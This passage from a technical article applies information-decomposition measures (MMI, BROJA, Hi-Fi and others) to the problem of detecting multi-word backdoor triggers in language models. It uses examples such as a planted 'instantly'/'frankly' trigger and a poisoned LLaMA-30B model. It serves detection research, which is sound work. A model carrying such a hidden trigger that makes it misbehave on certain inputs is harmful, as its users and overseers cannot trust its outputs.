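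Correlation between sources doesn't always reduce synergy. Van Santen and colleagues fix the correlations between two normally distributed sources and a target at 0.6 and 0.4, and vary only the correlation between the sources. Synergy exceeds redundancy when the sources' correlation is below 0.14 or above 0.90, and redundancy is larger in between.

Observed inputs can also suggest a trigger that doesn't exist. For example, one customer might use a prompt template that contains "instantly", "frankly" and an instruction that makes the model misbehave. If no other customer uses the two words together, the records will look like a perfect AND. Adding the words to ordinary prompts would show that they have no effect, and the tester could then look for the real cause in the template.

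Records of ordinary use still help testers choose cues, because a designed test can't find a cue that nobody thought to include. In this example, the records would lead the tester to the template, even though the first guess about which part of it mattered was wrong.

### A decomposition built on interventions

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, make the designed test part of the definition of synergy. They start from effective information (EI), an older measure of how strongly a system's inputs determine its output. It is the mutual information between the two when an experimenter sets the inputs at random, with every combination equally likely. For two yes-or-no cues, this means equal cells. Synergy is what remains of the joint effective information after subtracting the figure for each cue:

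Synergy = EI(both cues) − EI(cue 1) − EI(cue 2)

This gives 0.189 bits for AND, 1 bit for XOR and 0.194 bits for the "instantly" and "frankly" backdoor. It is the co-information with the sign reversed, so it equals the lower end of the range a tester would report in step 7. Yang and colleagues prove that it can't be negative when the experimenter sets the inputs independently. Bohm and colleagues derive the same formula by requiring a complete table of inputs and outputs.

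The method has no redundancy term because Yang and colleagues rely on the argument, given earlier for the AND gate, that independent cues cannot be redundant. MMI doesn't follow this principle and gives 0.275 bits of redundancy in the worked example. So although randomising the cues removes the distortion from correlated inputs, the split of information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts still depends on the choice of redundancy measure.

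Yang and colleagues tested the measure on a target that mixed one input with a sine of the product of two inputs, plus noise. Synergy was close to zero when the target depended only on the single input. As they gave more weight to the product, synergy rose until it made up most of the information. They also compared networks of eight binary nodes. Synergy was highest in a network where every node followed an XOR-like rule, and very low in a densely connected network whose nodes copied one another. The copying network also had very little total information, so this comparison doesn't show that separate effects produce no synergy.

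Yang and colleagues then applied the method to air pollution. Nobody can set a city's pollution at random, so they trained a model to forecast it and varied the model's inputs. The results therefore depend on how well the forecasting model represents the real atmosphere. A language model is easier to test in this respect, because the tester can set its prompts directly.

### A high score without a combined trigger

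Even with perfectly designed inputs, a model with no combined trigger can get a high score. For example, an OR scores the same as an AND. Swapping the labels in the worked example, as in the earlier comparison of AND and OR, gives a model with two separate one-word backdoors. It misbehaves on none of the clean prompts, 98.3% of prompts with only the first word, 98.7% with only the second and 99% with both. Its synergy under MMI is again 0.469 bits.

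Relabelling one cue doesn't change the score either. A behaviour that needs cue 1 to be present and cue 2 to be absent therefore scores the same as an AND. Two yes-or-no cues allow 16 truth tables, and eight of them share the AND's score. Only one of those eight, the AND itself, makes the behaviour occur only when both cues are present.

Synergy can also be positive when the effects of the cues add up. Suppose the activation rate is 0 with neither cue, 50% with either one and 100% with both. Each cue adds 50 percentage points, whether or not the other is present. If all four cue combinations are equally common, the joint information is 0.5 bits and each cue provides 0.189 bits alone. The synergy is therefore at least 0.5 − 2 × 0.189 ≈ 0.123 bits, and 0.311 bits under MMI.

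This happens because equal changes in a rate don't always remove equal amounts of uncertainty. Before the tester knows either cue, the activation rate is 50%. Learning cue 1 moves it to 25% or 75%, which removes 0.189 bits of uncertainty. Learning cue 2 then moves it another 25 points up or down, to 0%, 50% or 100%. This removes 0.311 bits, because in half of the cases no uncertainty remains. The cue learned second removes more uncertainty than the cue learned first, and the calculation counts the difference as synergy.

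Dividing synergy by the joint information makes the problem slightly worse. Under MMI, synergy is 62.3% of the joint information in this additive case and 61.6% in a perfect AND.

Van Santen and colleagues found that such cases are common. They simulated about 600 models in which each source had its own effect on the log-odds of the outcome, with no term for a combination of sources. MMI gave a synergy of more than 1% of the joint information in 86% of the models. In 46%, MMI gave a positive synergy even though the co-information did not guarantee any.

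Physicists have also found synergy in systems with only pairwise interactions, as *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) reports. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) gives the example of three magnetic spins, each of which tends to point the opposite way to the other two. They can't all be opposite to one another, and this conflict produces synergy even though each force acts between only two spins. According to *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026), synergy tends to be the dominant kind of information in large complex systems. Some synergy between two features of a large model would therefore be unsurprising.

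### Statistical and structural synergy

Antonacci, Barà and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistical to Structural Synergy*, propose a measure that ignores additive effects. They distinguish statistical synergy, a pattern in the data, from structural synergy, the predictive power that two sources have together beyond the best additive prediction. To estimate structural synergy, they compare how well two regression models predict, one with terms that combine the sources and one without.

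For a perfect AND with equal cells, the best additive prediction is a rate of −25% with neither cue, 25% with one and 75% with both. (An additive formula can produce impossible negative rates.) The true rates are 0%, 0% and 100%, so the prediction is wrong by 25 points in every cell. The average squared error is 0.25², or 1/16, the same value Van Santen and colleagues report for the AND gate. If the true rates are instead 0%, 50% and 100%, the additive prediction is exact and structural synergy is zero.

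Simulations by Antonacci and colleagues show that statistical synergy or redundancy can appear without any mechanism that combines the sources, and that a real combining mechanism can remain hidden when redundancy dominates. The AND with correlated cues is an example of the second case. Its co-information turned positive, but its structural synergy only fell from 0.063 to 0.04. Antonacci and colleagues also found significant structural synergy in climate data and brain recordings where redundancy dominated overall.

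The next table applies both measures to six patterns, with equal cells throughout. The rates for "James" and "Bond" are approximately those Sivapiromrat and colleagues measured. For prompts with neither word, the table uses the rate for an unrelated phrase.

| Pattern | Neither | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Both | Synergy, in bits | Structural synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.189 to 0.5 | 0.063 |
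| "Instantly" and "frankly" | 1% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 100% | 0.194 to 0.469 | 0.060 |
| OR | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.189 to 0.5 | 0.063 |
| Additive | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.123 to 0.311 | 0 |
| AND that works half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.018 to 0.156 | 0.016 |
| "James" and "Bond" | 21% | 43% | 41% | 87% | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.004 |

The most worrying result for a tester is that the additive pattern has more synergy than the AND that works half the time, about twice as much under MMI and about seven times as much by Yang and colleagues' formula. That AND is a real combined trigger, and Huang and colleagues' LLaMA-30B model behaved much like it when 5% of the training data contained the full trigger. A tester who ranked pairs by either measure would investigate the harmless combination first. Structural synergy ranks the two correctly but can't distinguish AND from OR, although the plain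 interaction contrast behind it has opposite signs for AND and OR.

Antonacci and colleagues treat structural synergy as evidence that the best prediction isn't additive, not as a direct identification of the mechanism. Whether effects are additive also depends on the scale. Two cues that each add the same amount to a score can produce an AND, as in the earlier two-factor example. Van Santen and colleagues vary the sharpness of the threshold in such a model. As the threshold becomes sharper, the model approaches a perfect AND and its synergy under MMI grows from 0.04 to 0.5 bits, although the effects on the log-odds remain purely additive.

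This affects the choice of null in step 8. Van Santen and colleagues recommend a standard statistical test of whether the data require a three-way term, one involving both sources and the target together. In simulations with 2,000 observations, the test gave false alarms in 3.5% to 7% of runs, near the intended 5%, and detected the interactions in every run that contained them. But a perfect AND needs no such term, so this test would miss the purest kind of combined trigger. In the worked example, the three-way part is about 0.03 bits, and it would be zero if the assumed 1% rate with neither word present were zero.

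An additive model of the activation rates is a better null for this purpose, because a perfect AND clearly departs from it. An OR departs from it just as far, so the tester still has to look at the rates to tell them apart. The score is calculated entirely from those rates, and two cues give only four of them. A score is mainly useful for choosing which tables of rates to read when there are too many pairs of cues to read them all.

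## Rival definitions of redundancy and what they change

A table of activation rates determines three mutual informations, but splitting these into four parts requires a redundancy measure. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition since 2010 and find no consensus on the best one. Much of the disagreement stems from a case that looks even simpler than AND.

### The two-bit copy

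Suppose the sources are two independent fair coin tosses and the target is a record of both results. Each toss provides 1 bit of information about the record, and together they provide 2 bits. The co-information is therefore zero, so redundancy and synergy are equal. If no part of the decomposition is negative, both can be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

Suppose a record lists the results of two independent fair coin flips. Intuitively, the coins' redundancy about the record should be zero, because they are independent and each accounts for a different half of it. But Williams and Beer's original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) argued in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that this can't be right.

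The same problem can arise in a test of a language model. In the earlier example, one cue makes answers rude and the other makes them wrong. If the tester records which of the four combinations occurred, the original measure and MMI both give 1 bit of synergy, as much as for XOR, even though the cues have separate effects.

Williams and Beer start from specific information, which is what a source provides about one particular outcome y:

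I(Y = y; X) = Σ p(x | y) log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Their redundancy takes the smaller of the two sources' figures for each outcome and then averages over outcomes:

Redundancy = Σ p(y) min[ I(Y = y; X₁), I(Y = y; X₂) ]

With two coins, each of the four records has a probability of 1/4. Learning either coin raises the probability of the true record to 1/2, a gain of 1 bit. This holds for every record, so the average minimum is also 1 bit. The formula compares how much information each coin gives and ignores what that information is. If both coins landed heads, the first rules out the two records that begin with tails, and the second rules out the two that end with tails.

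### The identity property and the relabelling objection

Harder and colleagues proposed an extra requirement, the identity property. When the target is a copy of both sources, the redundancy should equal the information that the sources have about each other:

Redundancy(X₁, X₂; (X₁, X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂)

Two independent coins then have no redundancy, and two coins that always match have 1 bit. Some researchers accept only a weaker version, which requires zero redundancy for independent sources but doesn't set a value for correlated ones.

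The main objection is that someone could rename the four records A, B, C and D without changing any probability. The target would then have no first and second halves for the coins to describe separately. Suppose the true record is A. Either coin rules out two of the other three records, so on the narrower question of whether the record is A, the coins provide the same information. Liardi and colleagues trace this argument to Finn and Lizier, who accept redundancy between independent coins. Chicharro instead keeps the intuition about separate halves and lets redundancy depend on what the target is made of.

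All 19 measures in the review are unaffected by relabelling, and several also have the identity property, so the two properties are compatible when there are two sources. They formally contradict each other only when there are at least three sources and negative parts are not allowed.

A different conflict does arise with two sources. Mutual information about a two-part target equals the information about the first part, plus the information about the second part once the first is known. Liardi and colleagues prove that redundancy can't follow this chain rule if it also follows Williams and Beer's three basic axioms:

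- The order of the sources makes no difference.
- The redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
- Adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source already determines one of the others.

Their counterexample is a target that records the first coin and whether the two coins match, which is the two-bit copy with different labels. If we start with whether the coins match, neither coin alone provides any information about that, so the redundancy is zero. Once we know whether they match, each coin determines the other, so both provide the same 1 bit about the first coin and the total is 1 bit. If we start with the first coin instead, the second coin provides no information about it, so the redundancy is again zero. Once we know the first coin, it provides no further information about whether the two match, so the total is zero.

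The same calculation therefore gives either of the disputed answers, depending on the order. So if a tester records two features of each response, such as rudeness and accuracy, decomposing one feature and then the other won't generally give the decomposition of the pair.

The two-bit copy also bears on AND if we accept that recording the target in more detail should never reduce redundancy. AND is a less detailed record of two coins than the copy, since it records only whether both landed heads. If the copy has no redundancy, AND can't have any either, and its synergy must be 0.189 bits. This conclusion doesn't hold for BROJA, one of the most widely used measures, because BROJA violates the premise. It gives no redundancy for the copy and 0.311 bits for AND, so discarding detail about the target creates redundancy.

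### BROJA and the decision argument

BROJA is named after the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. Griffith and Koch arrived at the same measure independently. The measure is motivated by a decision problem in which two people bet on the target, one after seeing source 1 and the other after seeing source 2. If the second person can do at least as well as the first whatever the payoffs are, then source 1 provides no information about the target that source 2 lacks.

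The statistician David Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when one could imitate source 1 by adding noise to source 2. The Blackwell property requires source 1 to have zero unique information in this case and no other.

How well each person can bet depends only on how their own source relates to the target. Bertschinger and colleagues concluded that redundancy and unique information should depend only on the two source–target tables, p(x₁, y) and p(x₂, y). BROJA considers every joint distribution Q that has the same two tables as the real one, and defines

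Redundancy = max over Q of [ I_Q(X₁; Y) + I_Q(X₂; Y) − I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y) ]

Synergy = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − min over Q of I_Q(X₁, X₂; Y)

The subscript Q means that the information is calculated from Q. For AND with equal cells, the same Q solves both problems:

| Cues in the prompt | Share in the real test | Activation rate | Share in Q | Activation rate in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
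| Only one | 50% | 0 | 0 | never arises |
| Both | 25% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

In both the real test and Q, each cue appears in half of the prompts, and the behaviour occurs on half of the prompts with that cue and none of those without it. But in Q the cues always appear together, so the second cue adds no information to the first, and the joint information is 0.311 bits. The synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits, the same as under MMI.

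For the two-bit copy, the two source–target tables determine the whole distribution, so the only possible Q is the real one. Its co-information is zero. BROJA therefore gives no redundancy and no synergy.

The AND table also illustrates a criticism of BROJA. The tester tossed a separate coin for each cue, yet the measure depends on an imaginary test in which the cues are always both present or both absent. Liardi and colleagues report the complaint that BROJA overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between sources in this way. Another criticism is that the betting argument is too narrow, because the rule that only the two tables matter fails in a broader class of games.

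Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, object that BROJA ignores how the sources depend on each other. BROJA fits cases where the sources are separate readings of the target, like two thermometers in one room. In a prompt test the direction of influence is reversed, because the tester sets the cues and the model's behaviour responds to them.

BROJA and MMI give the same results for the simplest designed tests. Suppose each cue appears in half of the prompts and the behaviour is scored yes or no. A cue's presence and absence then shift the activation rate from its average by equal amounts in opposite directions. We can imitate the cue with the smaller effect by flipping the other cue's value in some fraction of the prompts. By the Blackwell property, the weaker cue then has no unique information under BROJA, and MMI always assigns it none. Both therefore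 give the "instantly" and "frankly" backdoor 0.469 bits of synergy.

### Other measures without negative parts

MMI averages each source's information over outcomes and then takes the smaller figure, whereas the original measure takes the smaller figure for each outcome and then averages. Van Santen and colleagues prove that MMI is the only measure without negative parts that depends on those two averages alone. MMI is popular because it is simple, but it can't distinguish equal amounts of information from the same information, so it wrongly counts the separate effects of rudeness and inaccuracy as partly redundant.

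MMI causes a further problem when a tester compares one cue with a summary of the rest of the prompt. If the summary provides more information about the behaviour than the cue does, MMI always assigns the cue zero unique information and counts anything it adds as synergy. Van Santen and colleagues illustrate this with a target that is a weighted sum of two correlated sources plus noise. MMI gives 0.107 bits of synergy, 17% of the joint information, although redundancy dominates and the target involves no interaction between the sources.

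Harder and colleagues designed a measure that has the identity property. For each prediction that source 1 supports, they find the closest match that can be made by mixing source 2's predictions. They repeat this with the sources swapped and use the smaller of the two resulting amounts of information as the redundancy. The measure works for only two sources.

James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield proposed a measure of unique information based on dependency constraints. They start with a model in which the cues and the behaviour are unrelated, then add the observed relationships between pairs of variables one at a time. At each step they use the most random distribution that fits the relationships added so far. The unique information of cue 1 is the smallest increase, across all steps that link cue 1 to the behaviour, in the information the two cues together provide about the behaviour.

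For AND, the redundancy is calculated from a model in which the cues are related only through the behaviour. Prompts that trigger the behaviour all contain both cues. In the other prompts, each cue appears a third of the time, and in the model the two are independent. The cues are therefore both present or both absent in two-thirds of the model's prompts, and their mutual information is 0.082 bits. Taking this as the redundancy leaves 0.271 bits of synergy.

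The method has the identity property but gives a complete decomposition only for two sources. It also assigns redundancy to cues that the tester randomised separately, though less than BROJA does.

At the other extreme from MMI, Van Santen and colleagues show that Hi-Fi, a method for measuring feature importance, gives the smallest redundancy the equations allow when there are two sources. Hi-Fi compares the information between a source and the target before and after conditioning on the other source, and counts a decrease as redundancy and an increase as synergy. Goodwell and Kumar's rescaled redundancy also takes the smallest allowed value whenever the sources are independent, so in a randomised test it gives an AND 0.189 bits of synergy.

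This extreme has its own failures. In Griffith and Koch's example, either source alone determines a letter, but both are needed to determine a digit. Hi-Fi gives zero for both redundancy and synergy here because the two cancel out. Hi-Fi also misjudges two sensors that report the same fair bit with independent 10% error rates. It gives each sensor 0.211 bits of unique information, even though either would serve equally well for any bet on the bit.

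### Measures that allow negative parts

Pointwise measures look at individual cases before averaging. The pointwise information from a cue is log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], which is negative when the cue makes the actual outcome look less likely. For AND, the values in bits are:

| Prompt | Behaviour | From cue 1 | From cue 2 | From both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | No | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
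| Only cue 1 | No | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Only cue 2 | No | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 |
| Both cues | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When a tester sees cue 1, the chance of the behaviour rises from 25% to 50%. If cue 2 is absent, the behaviour doesn't occur, and cue 1 was misleading. Averaging a single-cue column gives the usual 0.311 bits.

Ince's measure calculates the co-information for each prompt and keeps it only where it has the same sign as all three information values used to compute it. For AND, this leaves only the prompts with neither cue, where the co-information is 0.415 + 0.415 − 0.415 = 0.415 bits. These are a quarter of all prompts, so the redundancy is 0.104 bits and the synergy is 0.292 bits.

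Finn and Lizier split each pointwise value into an informative part and a misinformative part. They take the minimum of each part across the sources, then subtract the misinformative minimum from the informative one. For AND, this gives 0.561 bits of redundancy, −0.25 bits of unique information for each cue and 0.75 bits of synergy. The synergy is well above its value under MMI.

Makkeh and colleagues define redundancy by the possibilities that both sources rule out. In XOR, when both cues are absent, the only prompt that both absences rule out is the one with both cues, where the behaviour doesn't occur. The behaviour occurs on two of the remaining three prompts, so excluding that prompt lowers the chance that it doesn't occur from 1/2 to 1/3. The pointwise redundancy is therefore log₂(2/3), or −0.585 bits. It is the same for all four prompts, so XOR has −0.585 bits of redundancy, 0.585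 bits of unique information from each cue and only 0.415 bits of synergy.

Supporters read a negative part as misinformation. The approach has an advantage, since according to Liardi and colleagues, only the measures of Finn and Lizier and of Makkeh and colleagues follow the chain rule for the target. But the parts no longer behave like amounts, so a tester told that "instantly" has −0.25 bits of unique information has no obvious next step. Van Santen and colleagues tested these measures on random distributions and found at least one negative part in 26% to 97% of cases, depending on the measure and the type of distribution.

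Ince's measure is also discontinuous, so a tiny change in the activation rates can make the result jump. It satisfies the fewest of the 20 properties in the review (five), while BROJA satisfies the most (16). These counts don't settle which measure is best, because some properties are much more contentious than others.

### Blackwell order and union information

Kolchinsky defines redundancy directly from Blackwell's comparison. He considers every variable Q that one could imitate by adding noise to source 1 and also by adding noise to source 2. Redundancy is the most information any such Q has about the target. The definition works for any number of sources and gives zero redundancy for the two-bit copy. For AND, each cue can imitate the other perfectly, so the redundancy is 0.311 bits.

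Gomes and Figueiredo show that Kolchinsky's redundancy can lead to negative synergy. They change the two-bit copy so that the two coins never both land heads and the other three results are equally likely. The pair now provides 1.585 bits and each coin 0.918 bits. Kolchinsky's redundancy is still zero, so the usual equations give a synergy of 1.585 − 2 × 0.918, or about −0.251 bits.

Kolchinsky drops the assumption that redundancy determines synergy. He defines union information separately, as the information that at least one of the sources provides, and defines synergy as the joint information minus the union information. This avoids negative values, but redundancy, unique information and synergy may not add up to the joint information.

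Gomes and Figueiredo propose their own measure of union information. They keep each source's relationship with the target but make the sources independent of each other given the target, then calculate the joint information in this altered distribution. For AND, the union information is 0.541 bits, which leaves 0.270 bits of synergy. Dependency constraints give almost the same synergy because both methods use the same altered distribution.

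In some cases, the altered distribution has more joint information than the real one, which would make synergy negative. Gomes and Figueiredo set synergy to zero in these cases, arguing that there is none if the sources do better separately.

### Starting from synergy

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *An operational information decomposition via synergistic disclosure*, define synergy first, using an idea from data privacy. Suppose someone who knows both sources wants to reveal as much as possible about the target without revealing anything about either source alone. Formally, they release a signal V that they calculate from the sources, and V must be independent of each one:

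Synergy = max I(V; Y), where V is independent of X₁ and of X₂

For two independent fair bits, the best signal is whether the bits match, so the synergy is the information this signal provides about the target. For XOR this is 1 bit. For AND it is 0.311 bits, because the behaviour occurs on half of the prompts where the cues match (both present or both absent) and on none of the others.

The two-bit copy gets 1 bit of synergy. Harder and colleagues objected to that answer, but here it has a clear meaning, because the record shows whether the coins match, and someone could pass on that fact without disclosing how either coin landed. Rosas and colleagues think of this as the sources' capacity for synergy.

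The drawback is that the other parts no longer satisfy the standard equations. For AND, the part that corresponds to redundancy is 0.5 bits, more than the 0.311 bits that either cue provides alone. Readers therefore can't compare it directly with redundancy in the other decompositions.

The table shows how these definitions differ. Each entry gives redundancy, then synergy, in bits.

| Measure | AND | XOR | Two-bit copy |
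|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0, 0.189 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082, 0.271 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| BROJA | 0.311, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Williams and Beer | 0.311, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| MMI | 0.311, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Kolchinsky, with the standard equations | 0.311, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ince | 0.104, 0.292 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Finn and Lizier | 0.561, 0.75 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Makkeh and colleagues | 0.123, 0.311 | −0.585, 0.415 | 0.415, 0.415 |
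| Rosas and colleagues | 0.5, 0.311 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

### One segment for all nonnegative decompositions

Many of these differences come down to a single number. Van Santen and colleagues show that every two-source decomposition without negative parts lies on one line segment. If C is the co-information, and [C]⁺ means C when it is positive and zero otherwise, then

Redundancy = [C]⁺ + δ

Synergy = [−C]⁺ + δ

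0 ≤ δ ≤ min[ I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y), I(X₁; Y | X₂), I(X₂; Y | X₁) ]

The overlap, δ, is zero under Hi-Fi and at its maximum under MMI. The data fix the segment's endpoints, and the redundancy measure determines which point on it applies.

Because of the upper limit on δ, nonnegative measures can disagree only when each cue provides some information alone. For XOR, or for a single-word trigger paired with an irrelevant word, at least one cue provides none, so δ must be zero and the measures agree. For AND, δ can be anything up to 0.311 bits, so redundancy can range from 0 to 0.311 bits and synergy from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

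The measures also come in a fixed order. Van Santen and colleagues show that several of them set redundancy to the largest co-information in some family of distributions, or to zero if none is positive. Hi-Fi's family contains only the real distribution. The family for dependency constraints also includes distributions with the same relationships between each pair of variables, plus the one where the sources are related only through the target. BROJA's family includes every distribution that matches the real one's two source–target tables, and MMI's includes every distribution that matches its two single-source informations. Each family contains the one before it, so redundancy never decreases from one measure to the next. The original measure and the one from Harder and colleagues fall between BROJA and MMI.

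This order held in all 800 random distributions that Van Santen and colleagues checked. BROJA was typically at the MMI end of the segment when all the variables were binary, and about 63% of the way along when they had three values.

The result doesn't cover measures with negative parts, which often fall outside the segment. It also doesn't cover the synergy measure from Rosas and colleagues, because that measure's parts don't satisfy the equations that define the segment.

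### When the choice changes a verdict

The table shows how much of the joint information is synergy for a perfect AND when its cues are common and when each appears in only 1% of prompts, as in the earlier example.

| Measure | Each cue in 50% of prompts | Each cue in 1% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 23% | 10% |
| Dependency constraints | 33% | 13% |
| BROJA and MMI | 62% | 55% |

A tester who investigates every pair with more than 50% synergy would catch this trigger in both settings with BROJA or MMI, and in neither with the other two definitions. The model and data are the same, so the results differ only because of how redundancy is defined.

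Synergy in bits depends much less on the choice of redundancy measure than on the choice of prompts. When the cues are rare, the nonnegative synergy values differ across measures by less than a factor of six, whereas making the cues common raises the MMI value by a factor of about 600.

The definitions sometimes disagree even on whether there is any synergy. In the earlier example of a perfect AND with correlated cues, the co-information was +0.249 bits. Hi-Fi gives zero synergy, dependency constraints give 0.101 bits, and BROJA and MMI give 0.361 bits. Randomising the cues independently avoids this particular problem.

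Rosas and colleagues compared synergy values across random distributions and found that BROJA, dependency constraints, Ince's measure and the original measure all correlated above 0.94 with one another. Their own measure correlated with these at around 0.70, and Finn and Lizier's at around 0.50. The high correlations suggest that the first four would usually rank pairs of cues in a similar order, though random distributions may not resemble the behaviour of a backdoored model.

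A harder test is the additive pattern from the previous section (0 with neither cue, 50% with either, 100% with both), which outscored a real AND that works half the time. With equal cells, the synergy in bits is:

| Pattern | Hi-Fi | Dependency constraints | BROJA and MMI | Rosas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect AND | 0.189 | 0.271 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| Additive | 0.123 | 0.168 | 0.311 | 0 |
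| AND that works half the time | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.156 | 0.138 |

Moving along the segment doesn't fix the problem, since the additive pattern scores higher than the weak AND in each of the first three columns. The definition from Rosas and colleagues fixes it. With fair, independent cues, it compares the average activation rate when the cues match with the average when they don't. In the additive pattern both averages are 50%, so the synergy is zero. In the weak AND they are 25% and 0, so the synergy is positive.

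This makes it the most useful of these scores for ranking pairs in a designed test, even though it fits the standard decomposition worst. It still gives OR and AND the same score, 0.311 bits.

For the nonnegative measures, the segment settles which claims depend on the definition:

| Claim about two cues | When every nonnegative measure agrees |
|---|---|
| Synergy is larger than redundancy, or smaller | Always, because the sign of the co-information decides it |
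| There is some synergy | When the co-information is negative |
| There is no synergy | When the weaker cue adds nothing once the stronger is known |
| The cue with more information has some unique information | Always |
| The cue with less information has some unique information | Never, because MMI always gives it none |
| Synergy is a particular number of bits, or a particular share | Only when the maximum overlap is zero |

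Arithmetic guarantees that the measures agree on whether redundancy or synergy dominates in a pair, so this agreement isn't evidence that a finding is robust. Van Santen and colleagues give the example of a preprint on networks of symptoms, which reported that its qualitative patterns were consistent across five measures, although the measures could not have differed on which dominated in each pair. The preprint also suggested that MMI may underestimate synergy, but no nonnegative measure gives more synergy than MMI does.

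The cautious end of the segment depends on what the tester wants to claim. Hi-Fi is the cautious choice for claims of synergy, because it never gives more synergy than the data guarantee, but it gives each cue the most unique information possible. MMI does the reverse, giving the most synergy and the least unique information possible. Van Santen and colleagues recommend reporting the co-information with the maximum overlap, so that readers can work out the whole range.

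## Three or more cues

A trigger can require more than two cues. Some of the planted backdoors described earlier, for example, used three-word triggers. With three cues, the split into redundant, unique and synergistic parts no longer covers every case. Cue 1 alone might provide the same information as cues 2 and 3 together, which is neither purely redundant nor purely synergistic.

### Eighteen parts instead of four

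Williams and Beer label each part with the smallest groups of cues that can supply it. The label {1}{23} covers information that is available from cue 1 alone, or from cues 2 and 3 together, but not from cue 2 or cue 3 alone. A label never includes both a group and a larger group that contains it, because the larger group can always supply whatever the smaller one can. Three cues allow 18 labels.

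| Labels | Number of parts | What can supply the information |
|---|---|---|
| {1}{2}{3} | 1 | Any single cue |
| {1}{2}, {1}{3}, {2}{3} | 3 | Either of two particular cues |
| {1}{23}, {2}{13}, {3}{12} | 3 | One particular cue, or the other two together |
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | Only one particular cue |
| {12}{13}{23} | 1 | Any two cues together |
| {12}{13}, {12}{23}, {13}{23} | 3 | Either of two particular pairs |
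| {12}, {13}, {23} | 3 | Only one particular pair |
| {123} | 1 | Only all three cues together |

These labels form the redundancy lattice, an ordering in which one label lies below another if every group in the upper label contains a group from the lower one. For example, {1}{2} lies below {1}. A redundancy measure gives the total information that the groups in a label share, which includes every part below that label. A tester finds the size of each part by working up from the bottom of the lattice and subtracting the parts below each label from that label's total.

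The number of parts grows much faster than the number of equations as cues are added. Each non-empty group of cues gives one equation, for its mutual information with the behaviour, so n cues give 2ⁿ − 1 equations.

| Cues | Parts | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |

The equations leave one free parameter with two cues, 11 with three, and 7,548 with five. With eight cues, the decomposition has more than 5 × 10²² parts, which is too many to list or interpret.

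### A three-cue AND and a three-cue parity trigger

Suppose a tester tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include each of three cues in a prompt, and the behaviour occurs only when all three are present. It occurs on one prompt in eight, which gives an entropy of 0.544 bits. The behaviour occurs on 25% of prompts with cue 1 and on none without it. Knowing whether cue 1 is present leaves an average uncertainty of 0.406 bits, so cue 1 provides 0.138 bits of information about the behaviour. If the tester knows whether cues 1 and 2 are present, the outcome is uncertain only when both are, which happens in a quarter of prompts. This leaves an average uncertainty of 0.25 bits, so the pair provides 0.294 bits.

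Under a parity rule, the behaviour occurs when the number of cues present is odd. If there are three or more cues and each is independently present half the time, knowing whether one or two of them are present leaves the rate at 50%, because the remaining cues determine whether the total is odd.

| Cues known | Information under AND, in bits | Information under parity, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.138 | 0 |
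| Two | 0.294 | 0 |
| Three | 0.544 | 1 |

What a test of cues 1 and 2 finds depends on what the tester does with cue 3.

| Cue 3 in the pairwise test | Three-cue AND | Three-cue parity |
|---|---|---|
| Never included | No activations | XOR, with 1 bit of synergy |
| Included in half of the prompts | 50% with both cues, otherwise zero; 0.018 to 0.156 bits of synergy | 50% in every cell, with no synergy |
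| Always included | Two-cue AND, with 0.189 to 0.5 bits of synergy | Reversed XOR, with 1 bit of synergy |

Randomising cue 3 therefore reveals the AND but masks the parity rule, and leaving it out does the opposite. In the randomised test, the three-cue AND looks exactly like the earlier two-cue AND that works half the time. A rate that stays near 50% is therefore a reason to check what the activating prompts have in common.

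The signal also weakens as the trigger includes more cues. In a five-cue AND with fair cues, each cue alone provides only 0.032 bits of information about the behaviour. Parity is less of a practical worry because, as with XOR, a tester can detect it by adding one cue at a time.

MMI splits the three-cue AND into 0.138 bits available from any single cue, 0.156 bits that need any two, and 0.25 bits that need all three. But the seven equations also allow a split in which {123} is zero and no part is negative. It has 0.138 bits in {1}{2}{3}, 0.031 bits in {12}{13}{23}, and 0.125 bits in each of {12}, {13} and {23}. A three-cue AND therefore need not have any three-way synergy, even though the behaviour never occurs without all three cues, whereas a two-cue AND must have at least 0.189 bits of synergy. For parity, the whole bit must be in {123} if no part is negative.

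### Requirements that conflict

With three cues, some properties that researchers want from a decomposition become incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proved this with an example in which cues 1 and 2 are independent fair coin flips, cue 3 is their XOR, and the target records all three. The target contains only 2 bits because any two cues determine the third, and each cue alone provides 1 bit about it.

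The proof assumes Williams and Beer's axioms, no negative parts, and the identity property, under which the redundancy of two sources about a record of both equals their mutual information. It runs as follows:

1. Any two of the cues are independent, so by the identity property they have no redundancy about a record of those two.
2. A record of all three cues is only a relabelling of a record of two. Each pair therefore has no redundancy about the full record either.
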